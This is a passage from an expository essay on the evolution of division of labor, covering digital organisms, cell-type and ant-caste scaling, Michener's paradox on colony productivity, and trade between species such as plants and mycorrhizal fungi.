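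The organisms also evolved ways to coordinate. In a version with 25 possible roles, one group lived on a five-by-five grid with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4. Each organism multiplied its row number by five and added its column number, which gave every member a different role. When Goldsby disabled the instructions for sensing location in the best groups from this version, the median score fell to zero and many groups could no longer replicate. Groups doing the nine logic tasks relied on messages instead, and disabling messaging had the same effect on them.

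Evidence from living animals is more limited. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* reports that ants lose time when they switch tasks, but notes that little empirical evidence had supported the idea that switching costs drive division of labor.

### Who gains from specialization

In all these models of cells and in Goldsby's main experiment, selection acts on the group as a whole. Michod explicitly takes groups as given and excludes selection among the cells inside them, so the model explains why a group that already reproduces as a unit would evolve specialists, but not how independent cells became such a unit.

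The assumption matters because specializing can lower a cell's own fitness. When *a* = 2, a generalist cell's individual fitness is 0.0625 and a specialist's is zero. Michod therefore describes both germ and soma cells as altruists. This sacrifice isn't a problem among clones, because all the cells share the same genes.

Goldsby tested how much group selection mattered in a separate experiment, where members of a group could differ genetically and the target was between 2 and 20 roles. When groups competed with each other, they generally evolved the target number of roles. When selection acted only on individuals, groups failed to evolve multiple roles on average, and the best reached only seven.

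Relatedness usually matters for the same reason. In *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, Cooper and West (2018) modeled groups whose members may have conflicting interests and found that division of labor usually evolved when specialization was efficient and conflict was low. The University of Oxford's *The evolution of division of labour* adds that it can evolve despite considerable conflict if cooperation is essential for survival or reproduction. But relatedness isn't enough by itself. The cells in small volvocine colonies are clones, yet they aren't divided into germ and soma.

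Unrelated partners can also gain by specializing if they can exchange what they make. Suppose two people each need food and shelter, and each person's welfare is the amount of food times the amount of shelter. With *a* = 2, a person who divides the day equally produces 0.25 of each and has a welfare of 0.0625. If one produces only food and the other only shelter, each makes 1 unit and can swap half of it. Both then have 0.5 of each good and a welfare of 0.25, four times as much. They don't need common goals, and either can stop trading. A sterile cell can't gain through exchange in this way, because other cells can't give it offspring of its own in return.

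Specialization can make it harder to leave a group or partner, though. Cooper and West found that selection favors extreme forms of specialization, in which some individuals depend completely on help from others. Similarly, many of Goldsby and colleagues' digital organisms lost the ability to perform tasks alone when switching costs were high. Those organisms were clones in groups that reproduced as units, so they had nothing to gain from being able to leave. A trader whose partner might leave, however, has a reason to keep some of a generalist's skills.

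## Why larger bodies and colonies have more kinds of parts

Whether specialization is beneficial also depends on the size of the group. Larger organisms tend to have more kinds of cells, and ant species with larger colonies tend to have more kinds of workers. Biologists call this pattern the size–complexity rule, where complexity means the number of different kinds of parts. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (Fisher, Shik and Boomsma, 2020) gives the example of the human body, which has about 100 trillion cells of more than 200 types. The far smaller alga *Volvox* has only two types.

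The rule that larger bodies and colonies have more kinds of parts may support the premise that the surplus from joining keeps growing with size. If a large group can use specialists that a small one can't, a group may keep finding new gains from dividing its labor as it grows.

Bell and Mooers (1997), in *Size and complexity among multicellular organisms*, estimated the number of cell types in a wide range of species and found that it rose with size, independently of the species' ancestry. At a given size, animals had more cell types than plants, and brown algae had fewer than either.

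*The Size-Complexity Rule* (Bonner, 2004) extends to societies the rule that larger bodies have more kinds of parts, but calls it rough compared with other rules about size. According to Bonner, an organism that evolves a larger body needs more kinds of parts, but an organism can evolve more kinds of parts without becoming larger. Size creates this need because, for instance, a cell deep inside a large animal can't take oxygen directly from the surroundings, so the animal needs some way of transporting it.

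### Reasons for the rule

One proposed reason is that larger groups have more tasks to do. A big ant colony has to move food and waste over longer distances than a small one.

Another reason is that larger groups can keep their specialists in steadier proportions. Assigning roles at random halved the average fitness of the two-cell group. With ten cells, an even split between helpers and reproducers gives a fitness of 5 × 5 = 25, while random assignment averages 22.5, or 90 percent of that. With a hundred cells, random assignment averages 99 percent of the even split's fitness. Size removes most of the penalty for poor coordination, but something else, such as accelerating returns, must still make specialists better than generalists. A large group can also lose a few specialists without losing a whole function.

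*The fitness costs of reproductive specialization scale inversely with organismal size* (Zhang, Libby and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason, which is that larger organisms lose less of their growth rate when some of their cells give up reproduction. Suppose an organism grows from a single cell, releases a tenth of its cells as offspring when it matures, and loses the rest. If it matures at 100 cells, each generation multiplies the population by 10 instead of 100. That is one tenfold step instead of two, so the growth rate falls by half. If it matures at a million cells, each generation multiplies the population by 100,000 instead of a million. That is five tenfold steps instead of six, so the growth rate falls by only a sixth. The larger organism loses the same share of its cells each generation, but it does so less often because it needs about 20 rounds of cell division to mature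 instead of about 7.

In general, if *N* is the number of cells at maturity and *p* is the share that reproduce,

share of growth rate lost = log(1/*p*) / log(*N*)

*Volvox aureus* has about 2,040 cells that don't reproduce and 8 that do. A colony grows from one cell to 2,048 in 11 doublings but produces only 8 offspring, the equivalent of 3 doublings. The species should therefore grow 3.7 times more slowly than if every cell reproduced. It does grow three to four times more slowly than its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas*, but this is only a rough test, since the two algae also differ in other ways.

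In the model, once an organism has sterile cells, evolving a larger body makes them less of a disadvantage, so having more of them becomes worthwhile. Size and specialization could therefore be correlated because each influences the other.

### Cell types

Fisher and colleagues studied 139 species from 14 lineages that became multicellular independently. For 126 of these species they knew both the number of cells and the number of cell types, and they fitted the relationship

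number of cell types = *a* × (number of cells)^*b*

The exponent *b* is the slope of the line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. If every additional cell were a new type, *b* would be 1. The actual slopes were much lower:

| Organisms | Slope *b* | Effect of ten times the cells | Variation that size explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.11 | 1.3 times the cell types | 64% |
| Below about 63,000 cells | 0.21 | 1.6 times the cell types | 61% |
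| Above about 63,000 cells | 0.07 | 1.2 times the cell types | 15% |

At the overall slope, an organism needs roughly 550 times as many cells to have twice as many types.

Among large organisms, size seems to set an upper limit on the number of cell types, but species can fall far below it. The fern *Helminthostachys zeylanica* has only five types, far fewer than other land organisms of its size, while the rainbow trout has 116. Land species average 25 types and aquatic species 8, and the difference remains after accounting for the number of cells. Fisher and colleagues suggest that land organisms may need more kinds of supporting tissue because air does not hold them up as water does. *Organismal size, metabolism and the evolution of complexity in metazoans* reports that the relationship with size holds between the major groups of animals but not among close relatives.

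The counts are uncertain because they come from a few earlier studies, and most are based on what cells look like. Methods that measure gene activity would probably distinguish more cell types.

Semrau's *Why isn't each cell its own cell type?* (2022) offers an explanation for the flattening slope. A new cell type often arises when one versatile type splits into two more specialized ones. The split leaves fewer cells to perform each function unless the body grows and feeds extra ones. A new type can spread only if its benefit outweighs this burden, and the benefit shrinks with each new type because later types mostly refine functions that the body already has.

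Let *N* be the number of cells and *K* the number of types. Semrau assumes that cost and benefit both change with *N* as power laws, and that every existing type divides the benefit of the next one by a constant factor. The number of types at which benefit and cost are equal is then

*K* = *A* + *B* × log₁₀(*N*)

where *A* and *B* are constants. Suppose that making a body ten times larger raises the benefit of a new type eightfold relative to its cost, and that each type halves the benefit of the next. The larger body then has room for three more types, because three halvings cancel an eightfold increase.

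One version of the model fits the data best with *A* = −0.29 and *B* = 1.29, so every tenfold increase in cells adds about 1.3 types. Going from 100 cells to 1,000 raises the number of types by 56 percent, from 2.3 to 3.6, while going from 100 billion to a trillion raises it by 9 percent, from 13.9 to 15.2.

This curve fits about as well as Fisher and colleagues' pair of lines and uses two adjustable constants instead of four. But the fit doesn't prove the explanation. Semrau chose a rapid decline in benefits because a slower one would have produced a single straight line, which the data had already ruled out. Direct measurements of fitness have not yet confirmed the rapid decline. The curve also describes a typical organism, and some species differ greatly from it. For a body with as many cells as a human's, the curve gives about 18 cell types.

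In a related explanation, Bell and Mooers proposed that a single specialized cell is of little use in a large organism because many other cells must share what it makes. They supported this by comparing bodies with ecological communities, where a new species has to support only itself and the number of species rises faster with size than the number of cell types does in bodies.

### Worker castes in ants

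Ants are a better test of cause and effect. They all descend from one ancestor, and their species have one to four physical worker castes. A worker develops the body form of its caste and keeps it for life, as with the large *Colobopsis* workers that plug nest entrances with their heads.

Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, collected data on 794 ant species. Colonies ranged from 7 workers to nearly 15 million, with a median of 300. Most species (76 percent) had only one worker caste, but multiple castes had evolved at least 27 separate times. A colony ten times larger had about 1.2 times as many castes on average.

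This correlation could have arisen in several ways. Having more castes might make a colony efficient enough to grow. Or the queen's mating habits might explain the pattern, since queens in larger colonies tend to mate with more males, which changes how closely the workers are related and how much they conflict. Bell-Roberts and colleagues used three methods to distinguish these possibilities:

- **Path analysis** compares different accounts of which traits influence which. Among four such accounts, the data from 94 species best supported the one in which colony size directly affected the number of castes and the queen's matings did not.
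- **Transition rate analysis** estimates how often lineages switched between small and large colonies and between one caste and several. Across 436 species, multiple castes evolved only in lineages with colonies of more than 300 workers.
- **Ancestral state reconstruction** estimates the traits of extinct ancestors from those of living species. The ancestors of lineages that gained castes had colonies of about 1,025 workers, compared with 282 for the ancestors of lineages that kept a single caste.

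All three methods suggest that large colonies came first, but they use the same data and evolutionary trees, so they are not independent tests. The reconstructed colony sizes are also very uncertain, with ranges of 137 to 9,065 workers and 40 to 1,591 workers.

Bell-Roberts and colleagues used the head widths of 1,064 workers from 152 species to study variation in worker size. Workers in larger colonies varied more in size, but three causal models fit about equally well, and in one of them variation in worker size led to larger colonies. Among species with a single caste, the evidence favored this direction. Colony size may therefore help explain distinct castes without explaining the smaller differences that might come before them.

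The pattern also doesn't seem to extend to bees and wasps. A honey bee colony can have tens of thousands of workers, all with the same body form. Vespine wasps appear to have no physical worker castes, and among bees only some stingless species have two such castes. Biologists have suggested that a powerful sting makes soldiers less necessary, or that the need to fly limits how much workers can differ in size. Bell-Roberts and colleagues point out that there are too few relevant evolutionary events to test these ideas well.

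### Queens and workers

Colony size may also affect how much workers differ from queens. When a queen dies in a small colony, each worker has a fair chance of replacing her, so a worker would lose a lot by giving up the ability to reproduce. In a colony of thousands, the chance is slight, so a worker loses little by specializing in helping. A larger colony also needs a more fertile queen.

Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, used data from 546 ant species to test whether larger colonies favor greater size differences between queens and workers. In the driver ant *Dorylus nigricans*, a queen has about 350 times the volume of the smallest workers. Path analysis and transition rates both suggested that larger colonies had favored greater size differences. However, ancestral reconstruction gave no significant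 result, and an earlier study by Matte and LeBoeuf could not determine whether larger colonies had caused the greater size differences or the reverse.

The evidence on fertility is less clear. Path analysis of 44 species suggested that larger colonies and less fertile workers each favored the other. In an analysis of 124 species, workers were more likely to lose the ability to mate in large colonies than in small ones, but there was no sign that this loss affected colony size. Turner and colleagues found no link between colony size and complete sterility.

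Complete worker sterility is also reversible. Lineages have evolved it about 17 times and lost it about 20 times, and it now exists in 42 percent of the species. Even where workers can reproduce, they rarely do. In 95 percent of species with data, workers produce no offspring while the colony functions normally. Turner and colleagues infer that the workers of the earliest ants were probably fertile but already left reproduction to the queen.

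### What marks a new individual

Size and specialization tend to increase together, so either might seem to mark the point at which a group becomes an individual. In *Operationalizing major evolutionary transitions*, Carmel and Shavit (2019) compared four possible indicators across algae, other multicellular organisms and animal colonies: size, specialization in reproduction, specialization in other tasks, and inseparability, meaning that members can't survive and complete their life cycle apart from the group. The table shows how they classified some of the groups.

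| Group | Number of cells or animals | Inseparable | Reproductive specialists | Other specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetrabaena* (alga) | 4 | no | no | no |
| *Pandorina* (alga) | 8–16 | yes | no | no |
| *Volvox* (alga) | about 10,000 | yes | yes | no |
| Slime molds | about 1 million | no | no | no |
| Sponges | 10 billion to 1 trillion | yes | yes | yes |
| Halictine bees | about 100 | no | no | no |
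| Bumble bees | about 100 | yes | partly | no |
| Honey bees | 10,000–100,000 | yes | yes | no |

Size alone is a poor marker of whether cells can live separately. A slime mold's fruiting body can contain up to two million cells that are able to live separately, whereas *Pandorina* has at most 16 cells and they can't. Specialization is not a much better marker, because *Pandorina* has no specialized cells.

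Carmel and Shavit conclude that inseparability marks the new individual and helps drive the transition. In the algae, it appears before reproductive specialization, and in the other groups the two appear together. They argue that a member that can't survive alone has less to gain from cheating, because cheating would damage the group it depends on.

The classification is too coarse to establish this order firmly. Only the algae show inseparability coming first, and Carmel and Shavit call one of them, *Gonium*, inseparable in the text but not in their table. They also treat ants as a single entry with at least a million workers and several worker forms, although Bell-Roberts and colleagues found a median colony size of 300 and a single caste in most species.

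The conclusion is also partly true by definition, since West and colleagues' conditions for a completed transition already include inseparability. Their other condition is that there is little conflict, which doesn't follow from inseparability. In the stochastic corrector model, for example, the A molecules crowd out the B molecules they need.

Human societies are another difficult case. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) applies the same indicators to the past 12,000 years. Hunter-gatherers had two to four specialized roles, and a few members of a band could sometimes leave and found another. The Mesopotamian city-states that emerged about 5,800 years ago had more than ten crafts, and a modern American list has 5,412 occupations. Carmel reasons that as people specialized, they became almost unable to live apart from society, and suggests that humanity may be going through a transition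 in individuality.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* accepts that people have become more dependent on one another but argues that this doesn't make a society an entity that reproduces on its own. Human societies also lack reproductive specialists. A baker who depends on farmers and millers can still buy flour from someone else or move to another country. The baker needs a trading system but isn't bound to a particular group, and only that kind of bond resembles merger. Inseparability is therefore a better sign of a new individual than size or specialization, but it isn't enough without shared interests and ties to one particular whole.

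### From specialization to fusion

The ant studies don't test whether the advantages of large-scale specialization push separate units to fuse, though the size–complexity rule could suggest that they do. Bell-Roberts and colleagues and Turner and colleagues apply the hypothesis only to lineages that have already made a major transition, and Turner and colleagues leave open whether group size has the same effect in insects that haven't. All ants descend from a species that already lived in colonies, so their history can show what happened as colonies grew but not why solitary ancestors joined together.

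Fisher and colleagues compared lineages that became inseparable with similar ones that didn't, looking at habitat and at how groups form. In all eight lineages that became multicellular in water, groups form when daughter cells stay attached after division, and six of these lineages can now live only as multicellular organisms. Of the six lineages that became multicellular on land, four form groups by gathering separate cells, and five still switch between single-celled and multicellular life. The exception is the fungi, whose cells also stay together after division. Fourteen lineages are a small sample, and the fungi are hard to classify. Even so, the pattern suggests that relatedness among the cells mattered for permanent union, and it can be explained without any effect of size.

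Organisms can also become large by joining together. *Hierarchical complexity and the size limits of life* (Heim, Payne and Finnegan, 2017) attributes most of the increase in organisms' size over the history of life to two jumps in complexity, not to gradual growth between them. If organisms became large by joining and then evolved more kinds of parts, size and specialization would be correlated even if the prospect of specializing had never caused organisms to join.

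The rule therefore supports only the narrower claim that a unit tends to gain more kinds of specialist as it grows. An AI developer or a merged agent might do the same, but that would give separate systems no particular reason to merge. In Bell and Mooers' comparison, the number of species in a community rises faster with size than the number of cell types in a body, which suggests that diversity can increase faster without fusion. However, those species compete as well as depend on one another, and nothing makes them work toward a common product.

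## Whether workers in larger insect colonies produce less

For decades, biologists widely believed that workers in larger insect colonies each produce less than workers in smaller ones. The belief came from *Reproductive efficiency in relation to colony size in hymenopterous societies* (Michener, 1964), which compared colonies of different sizes in 18 species of ants, bees and wasps. For most species, Michener divided the number of young in a nest by the number of adult females. Larger colonies always produced more in total, but output per female fell with colony size in all but two species.

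If workers in larger colonies each produce less, returns are decreasing and a female does best on her own. Natural selection should then favor ever smaller colonies until females live alone, yet some ant colonies have millions of workers. Biologists called this Michener's paradox and spent decades proposing solutions. *Five decades of misunderstanding in the social Hymenoptera* (Jeanne, Loope and colleagues, 2022) found that the paradox probably does not exist in most groups of species.

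### Safety and kinship

One proposed solution is that larger colonies survive better, because they have more defenders and are less likely to lose all their workers by bad luck.

Another is kin selection, since a female who helps her relatives can pass on her genes through their offspring, but kinship alone can't resolve the paradox. Suppose a lone female raises 10 offspring and two sisters together raise 16. A female who joins her sister adds only 6 offspring, so she would do better to raise 10 of her own, even if she were as closely related to her sister's offspring as to her own. The same is true whenever output per female falls with group size, because each newcomer then adds less than she could produce alone.

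Kinship matters much more if nesting alone is dangerous. *Predictors of nest growth* (Grinsted and Field, 2018) reports that more than 90 percent of single-founder nests fail in the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. Suppose nine in ten lone nests fail, but only half of nests with two sisters do, so that a lone female raises 1 offspring on average and a pair raises 8. A female who joins her sister gives up 1 expected offspring and adds 7 to her sister's, which is worthwhile even if each of her sister's offspring counts only a fifth as much as her own.

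A group also protects the work of a helper who dies, because the others can finish raising the young that she fed.

A queen who produces workers first might die before producing any new queens or males. In 2015, Fu and colleagues argued that this risk helps explain why insect societies rarely evolve. Field and Toyoizumi (2019), in *The evolution of eusociality*, found that the problem disappeared from the same model under the more realistic assumptions that workers take over egg-laying if the queen dies and that each additional worker raises productivity a little.

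### Steadier food supplies

In 1991, Wenzel and Pickering suggested that larger groups also have a steadier food supply. Suppose each forager collects an average of 10 milligrams of food a day, with a standard deviation of 5 milligrams. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day is from the average. If the foragers' luck is independent, one forager's bad day often coincides with another's good day. The standard deviation of the total then grows only with the square root of the number of foragers, *n*, so

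standard deviation of food per forager = 5 / √*n*

The average yield is 10 milligrams per forager at every group size, but the standard deviation of a group's yield per forager falls from 5 milligrams for a lone forager to 2.5 for a group of four and 0.5 for a group of a hundred.

A steady food supply is useful because females lay eggs before they know how much food they will find. Suppose a lone female will find enough food for either one or three larvae, with equal probability. If she lays three eggs, two of the larvae starve in a bad season. If she lays one, food for two more goes to waste in a good season. If two females share their food and lay four eggs between them, they will have exactly enough for all four larvae half the time.

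*Evolution of sociality by natural selection on variances in reproductive fitness* (Stevens, Hogendoorn and Schwarz, 2007) tested this idea in the Australian bee *Exoneura nigrescens*. Females raise their young together in burrows inside old flower stalks. The young share the food, so their total weight indicates how much the group has collected. This weight varied less, relative to its average, in nests with more females. Nests with one or two females also had fewer young in early summer than in early spring, which suggests the females had laid more eggs than they could feed. Nests with three or four females showed no significant loss.

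Predators may explain part of this pattern. Jeanne and colleagues note that ants often raid the nests of such bees, and that nests with one female are the most likely to contain no young. Evidence from birds is also mixed. Reed and Walters found that breeding success was often more variable when birds had helpers, although differences in habitat could have caused this.

Stevens and colleagues add that selection can favor steady reproduction even when it doesn't raise the average number of offspring. A family line that leaves one offspring per parent in one generation and three in the next has three grandchildren per founder, while a line that leaves two each time has four. The effect is strongest when a bad year harms most of a family line at once. Sharing food within a nest gives little protection against such years, because a drought reduces every forager's catch.

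### What Michener's counts missed

Michener used the number of young as a stand-in for a colony's ability to produce new queens and males. This works reasonably well for new colonies, which put nearly all their effort into growth, but less well for mature ones, whose workers also store food, defend the nest and feed adult queens and males.

Jeanne and colleagues illustrate the problem with a species in which each worker collects enough food to raise two young or maintain two adults. A colony of 50 workers has 100 young, or 2 per worker. A colony of 200 workers has 350 young and also feeds 50 adult queens and males that do no work. Counting only the young gives 1.75 per worker, but the workers support 400 insects altogether, which is again 2 per worker.

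Michener's honey bee data had a similar gap because they covered young but not honey. Other researchers found that colonies of 60,000 bees stored 1.54 times as much honey per bee as colonies of 15,000.

Some of the ant data came from experiments whose design guaranteed that output per worker would fall as group size increased. Each group had between 5 and 320 workers and received 50 larvae to raise, so the maximum average per worker fell from 10 larvae in the smallest groups to 0.16 in the largest, however efficient the workers were.

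Counting young instead of weighing them also makes large colonies look less productive. In the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, larger colonies made fewer new workers per existing worker each day, but the mass and energy content of those new workers did not fall. This can happen if larger colonies raise bigger workers. A colony that raises 60 workers weighing 1 milligram each and 8 weighing 5 milligrams each produces the same total weight as one that raises 100 1-milligram workers, but it has only 68 new workers. Jeanne and colleagues found 28 data sets that included both counts and weights. In 26 of them, larger colonies compared better with smaller ones by weight than by count.

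Jeanne and colleagues conclude that none of Michener's data sets is compelling evidence that efficiency falls as colonies grow. The best one comes from Morgan Webb, who followed colonies of the bumble bee *Bombus pensylvanicus* through most of the season and counted all the workers, queens and males they produced. Colonies with more workers produced more queens and males per worker, which suggests that efficiency rises with size. But plentiful food could have made some colonies both larger and more productive.

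### Output per worker across species

Jeanne and colleagues then collected 215 data sets on 80 species, nearly all from after 1964. They included only studies that compared colonies at similar stages of development, and excluded colonies that had failed so that differences in survival would not affect the measure of efficiency. The table shows the number of data sets in which output per female rose, fell or did not clearly change with colony size.

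| Group | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bees | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Bumble bees | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Yellowjacket wasps | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Swarm-founding wasps | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Ants | 6 | 27 | 12 |
| Bees with small colonies | 15 | 48 | 23 |
| Independent-founding paper wasps | 3 | 23 | 33 |

Swarm-founding wasps start a nest with many workers, while independent-founding wasps start one alone or in small groups without workers.

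"No clear change" may only mean that a study was too small to detect a change, and some studies had as few as seven colonies. Combining many studies in a meta-analysis reduces this problem. Jeanne and colleagues used the relationship

colony output = *k* × (colony size)^*b*

where *k* is a constant. Output per worker is constant if the exponent *b* is 1, falls with size if *b* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

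Across 109 estimates from 49 species, the exponent *b* was 0.95, not significantly different from 1. For the groups with large colonies it was 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.10. An exponent of 0.95 means that a colony with ten times as many workers produces about 11 percent less per worker. With 0.99, the loss is about 2 percent, but the interval runs from a 22 percent loss to a 26 percent gain.

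The results contradict a general rule that output per worker declines as colonies grow, but they don't prove that it stays exactly constant. They also varied more than chance would explain, so output per worker probably does rise or fall with colony size in some species. The analysis compares colonies within species, so it can't show whether species with huge colonies are more efficient than species with small ones.

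Output per worker could stay roughly constant because gains and losses cancel out. Foragers from a large colony may have to travel farther, and crowded workers may get in each other's way, but workers in a large colony spend less time waiting for one another. In the wasp *Polybia occidentalis*, foragers hand building materials to other workers at the nest. Colonies averaging 512 adults did a standard amount of building in 57 percent of the time that colonies averaging 32 adults needed, mainly because workers spent less time waiting for these transfers.

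Some foraging methods may be worthwhile only in very large colonies. In some populations of leafcutter ants, a few workers climb a tree, cut pieces of leaf and drop them for others to collect. In one study, the ants on the ground found only about half the pieces. At that rate, each recovered piece takes two cuts, so the method saves energy only if climbing up and down the tree takes more energy than cutting and dropping another piece. Jeanne and colleagues suspect that small colonies would recover too few pieces for the method to save energy, but nobody has tested this.

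### Groups with falling output

Output per female does seem to fall as group size increases in independent-founding paper wasps and in some halictid bees (sweat bees). Both often live in small groups where several females could reproduce and compete to do so.

Grinsted and Field measured the growth of 65 *Polistes dominula* nests in southern Spain before the first workers emerged. According to their model, adding a third wasp to a group of two makes the nest grow 23 percent faster. Adding an eleventh wasp to a group of ten speeds growth by only 0.7 percent, and adding a twelfth slows it by 1 percent. The exact point where growth levels off is uncertain because only eight nests had more than eight wasps.

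Earlier work found that newcomers worked harder than the existing helpers, so they don't seem to be lazy. But wasps of a given rank tend to work less hard in larger groups. A helper may inherit the nest if the dominant female dies, so she has a reason to save her strength. She can also leave to join another group or start her own nest.

Jeanne and colleagues found no general decline in output in the species with large colonies, where workers have much less chance of reproducing. This fits the idea that conflict makes larger groups less efficient, although the species also differ in many other ways. It suggests returns to scale depend partly on whether a group's members share the same interests. In *P. dominula*, however, groups of closer relatives did not build faster.

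Some ants with small colonies may also be exceptions. Kramer, Scharf and Foitzik (2014), in *The role of per-capita productivity in the evolution of small colony sizes*, studied eight species that nest in cavities and found that output per worker fell with colony size in six. The decline weakened in most of the data when Jeanne and colleagues excluded colonies without a queen. In one species, colonies could reduce the loss by spreading across several nests while each remained a single colony, perhaps because this shortened the trips for food.

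### Energy use in laboratory ants

Laboratory colonies of another small ant, *Temnothorax rugatulus*, show a steeper decline. Their energy use rose in proportion to colony size to the power 0.78, and their number of young to the power 0.49. Per worker, a colony twice as large as another therefore used 14 percent less energy but had 30 percent fewer young, so it used 22 percent more energy for each of its young.

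Fewell and Harrison (2016), in *Scaling of work and energy use in social insect colonies*, report that larger colonies consistently use less energy per gram of body mass, but that in colonies with this pattern, the efficiency of raising young tends to stay constant or improve.

Laboratory conditions may explain some of the difference. Jeanne and colleagues warn that artificial nests can create inefficiencies that wouldn't arise in the wild. In one experiment with the ant *Myrmica rubra*, larvae gained an average of 0.74 milligrams in a week in a group with 30 workers and 190 larvae, compared with 1.23 milligrams in ten groups with 3 workers and 19 larvae each. But the workers in the large group had piled up the larvae and couldn't reach many of them. The low ceilings of natural nests would probably prevent such piles.

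In another experiment, small fire ant colonies produced 50 percent more young per worker than colonies four times as large. Every colony had only one queen, so the larger ones may have had more workers than they needed to raise her young. The *Temnothorax* figures have a further weakness because they are counts of young, not weights.

### What constant returns imply

If output per worker is roughly constant, large colonies can evolve without their workers becoming more productive, as long as size brings some other advantage, such as safety or a steadier food supply. The meta-analysis excluded failed colonies, so its results leave out any survival advantage. Even if total output scales with colony size to the power of 0.95, a colony that grows tenfold makes up for its 11 percent loss per worker if its chance of surviving to reproduce rises from 80 to 90 percent.

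This weakens the case that gains from joining keep growing with size, because survival can't rise above 100 percent and each further reduction in risk takes many more members. A group of a hundred independent foragers removes 90 percent of the variation that a lone forager faces, and growing to ten thousand removes only another nine percentage points. Safety and steadiness can therefore explain why animals live in groups, but the added benefit from each new member shrinks as the group grows.

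Animals can also share risk without becoming parts of one larger individual, as vampire bats do when they share blood.

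## Exchange between species that do not fuse

Different species can divide labor and exchange what they produce while still reproducing separately. Some of these exchanges are very large and hundreds of millions of years old, so they bear on the premise that merger captures the surplus from joining better than trade does.

### Choosing a partner

*Biological markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) compared such exchanges with human markets. It examined how the terms change when one partner can choose among several, whereas most earlier models of cooperation took a pair of partners as given and focused on how each could keep the other from cheating.

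Their example is an imaginary snake that guards its nest in a desert. A bird can lay its own eggs there, safe from predators, and its tail shades the snake's eggs. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird with a place in the nest has six eggs, minus the equivalent of one egg if it grows a short tail or three if it grows a long one.

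If only one bird applies, it does best with a short tail. The snake will accept it, since four surviving eggs are better than two. If two birds apply, the snake takes the one with the longer tail, or picks at random if the tails are equal. The table shows what a bird gets on average.

| Bird's own tail | Rival has a short tail | Rival has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −1 |
| Long | 3 | 0 |

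Each bird does better with a long tail whatever its rival does, so both grow one. The snake then gets six eggs instead of four, and the successful bird gets three instead of five. The total for the pair is nine either way, so competition only changes how the partners divide the gain, while the unsuccessful bird grows a long tail without any benefit.

Real animals show similar effects. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes also bite healthy tissue. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, report that clients who can't travel to another cleaner get worse service than clients who can. In an experiment with wild vervet monkeys, a low-ranking female received the most grooming when she alone could provide food for her group, and much less once a second female could provide it too.

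Choice can also discourage cheating. The Hawaiian bobtail squid takes in luminous bacteria from the sea after hatching, and their light hides its silhouette from below. The squid somehow gets rid of bacteria that stay dark, so those that produce light do better. But *Game theory in biology* points out that a cheat free to switch partners may exploit one after another, unless switching lowers its fitness or the partners are good at detecting cheats.

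Other market models address which species should trade at all. Science News (1998) reported that Mark Schwartz and Jason Hoeksema had adapted comparative advantage, an old economic idea, to partnerships between species. Two species can gain by specializing and trading if they differ in how much of one resource they give up to acquire the other, even if one species is better at acquiring both. Hoeksema and Schwartz extended the model in *Expanding comparative-advantage biological market models*, where the gain also depends on how much of each resource the partners need and on how steeply a species' supply of one resource falls as it acquires more of the other.

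### Plants and fungi

About 70 percent of plant species exchange resources with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow into roots and spread fine threads through the soil. The fungi supply phosphorus and other nutrients, and the plants supply sugars and fats. According to *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues, 2026), some fungi provide up to 80 percent of a plant's phosphorus, and plants give these fungi an average of 6 percent of the carbon they take from the air. The partnership is more than 400 million years old. Plants usually have several fungal partners at once, and the fungi have several plant partners.

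Gregory Wyatt and colleagues modeled this exchange in *A biological market analysis of the plant-mycorrhizal symbiosis* and found that selection can lead each trader to divide its goods among its partners in proportion to what it receives from them. Suppose ten fungi each deliver one unit of phosphorus to a plant, so each gets 10 percent of the carbon on offer. If one fungus halves its delivery, it supplies 0.5 of the 9.5 units, and its share of the carbon falls to about 5 percent. If it were the plant's only fungus, it would get all the carbon on offer however much it delivered. The model therefore favors trade when individuals have more partners to choose from.

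*Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment suggesting that plants and mycorrhizal fungi both reward better partners. Plants gave more carbohydrates to the more cooperative fungi, and fungi transferred more nutrients only to roots that provided more carbohydrates. Kiers and colleagues concluded that neither side controls the other. Legumes have more power over their nitrogen-fixing bacteria, the rhizobia. Discover's *The world's biggest market and it's underground* explains that the plant can starve unproductive rhizobia of oxygen, and that the rhizobia cannot retaliate.

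### Do plants really reward better fungi?

Researchers have since disputed how general these rewards are. A lack of water or nutrients slows a plant's growth more than its photosynthesis, so the plant may have carbon that it can't use to grow. Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues (2024), in *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?*, consider whether this surplus flows to whichever fungus draws the most. A large, active fungus would then receive more carbon and deliver more nutrients, which would look like a reward even if the plant was not responding to the nutrients.

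Bunn and colleagues found 13 papers that compared different fungi on the same plant. Plants gave more carbon to the better fungi in eight trials but not in seven others. None of the studies measured all the carbon each fungus used, so even the eight favorable trials can't rule out the alternative. Three studies found that a fungus delivered more nutrients when it shared a plant with a more productive fungus, as expected if fungi compete for carbon.

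The review also pooled 43 papers on plants grown in shade, where carbon is scarce. Plants with fungi grew more than plants without them, and the advantage disappeared when researchers added fertilizer. If feeding fungi came at the expense of growth, shade should have been especially hard on plants with fungi. Bunn and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits the surplus explanation better, but they don't regard market models as refuted.

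Bisot and colleagues have since measured the exchange in real time. They filmed fungal networks growing from carrot roots, then estimated carbon use from the networks' volume and phosphorus delivery from their surface area. On average, the fungi used about 3 grams of carbon for each gram of phosphorus they delivered. The ratio was similar across five fungal strains but differed between carrot varieties. When the dish contained less phosphorus, the networks grew about half as densely, but the ratio barely changed.

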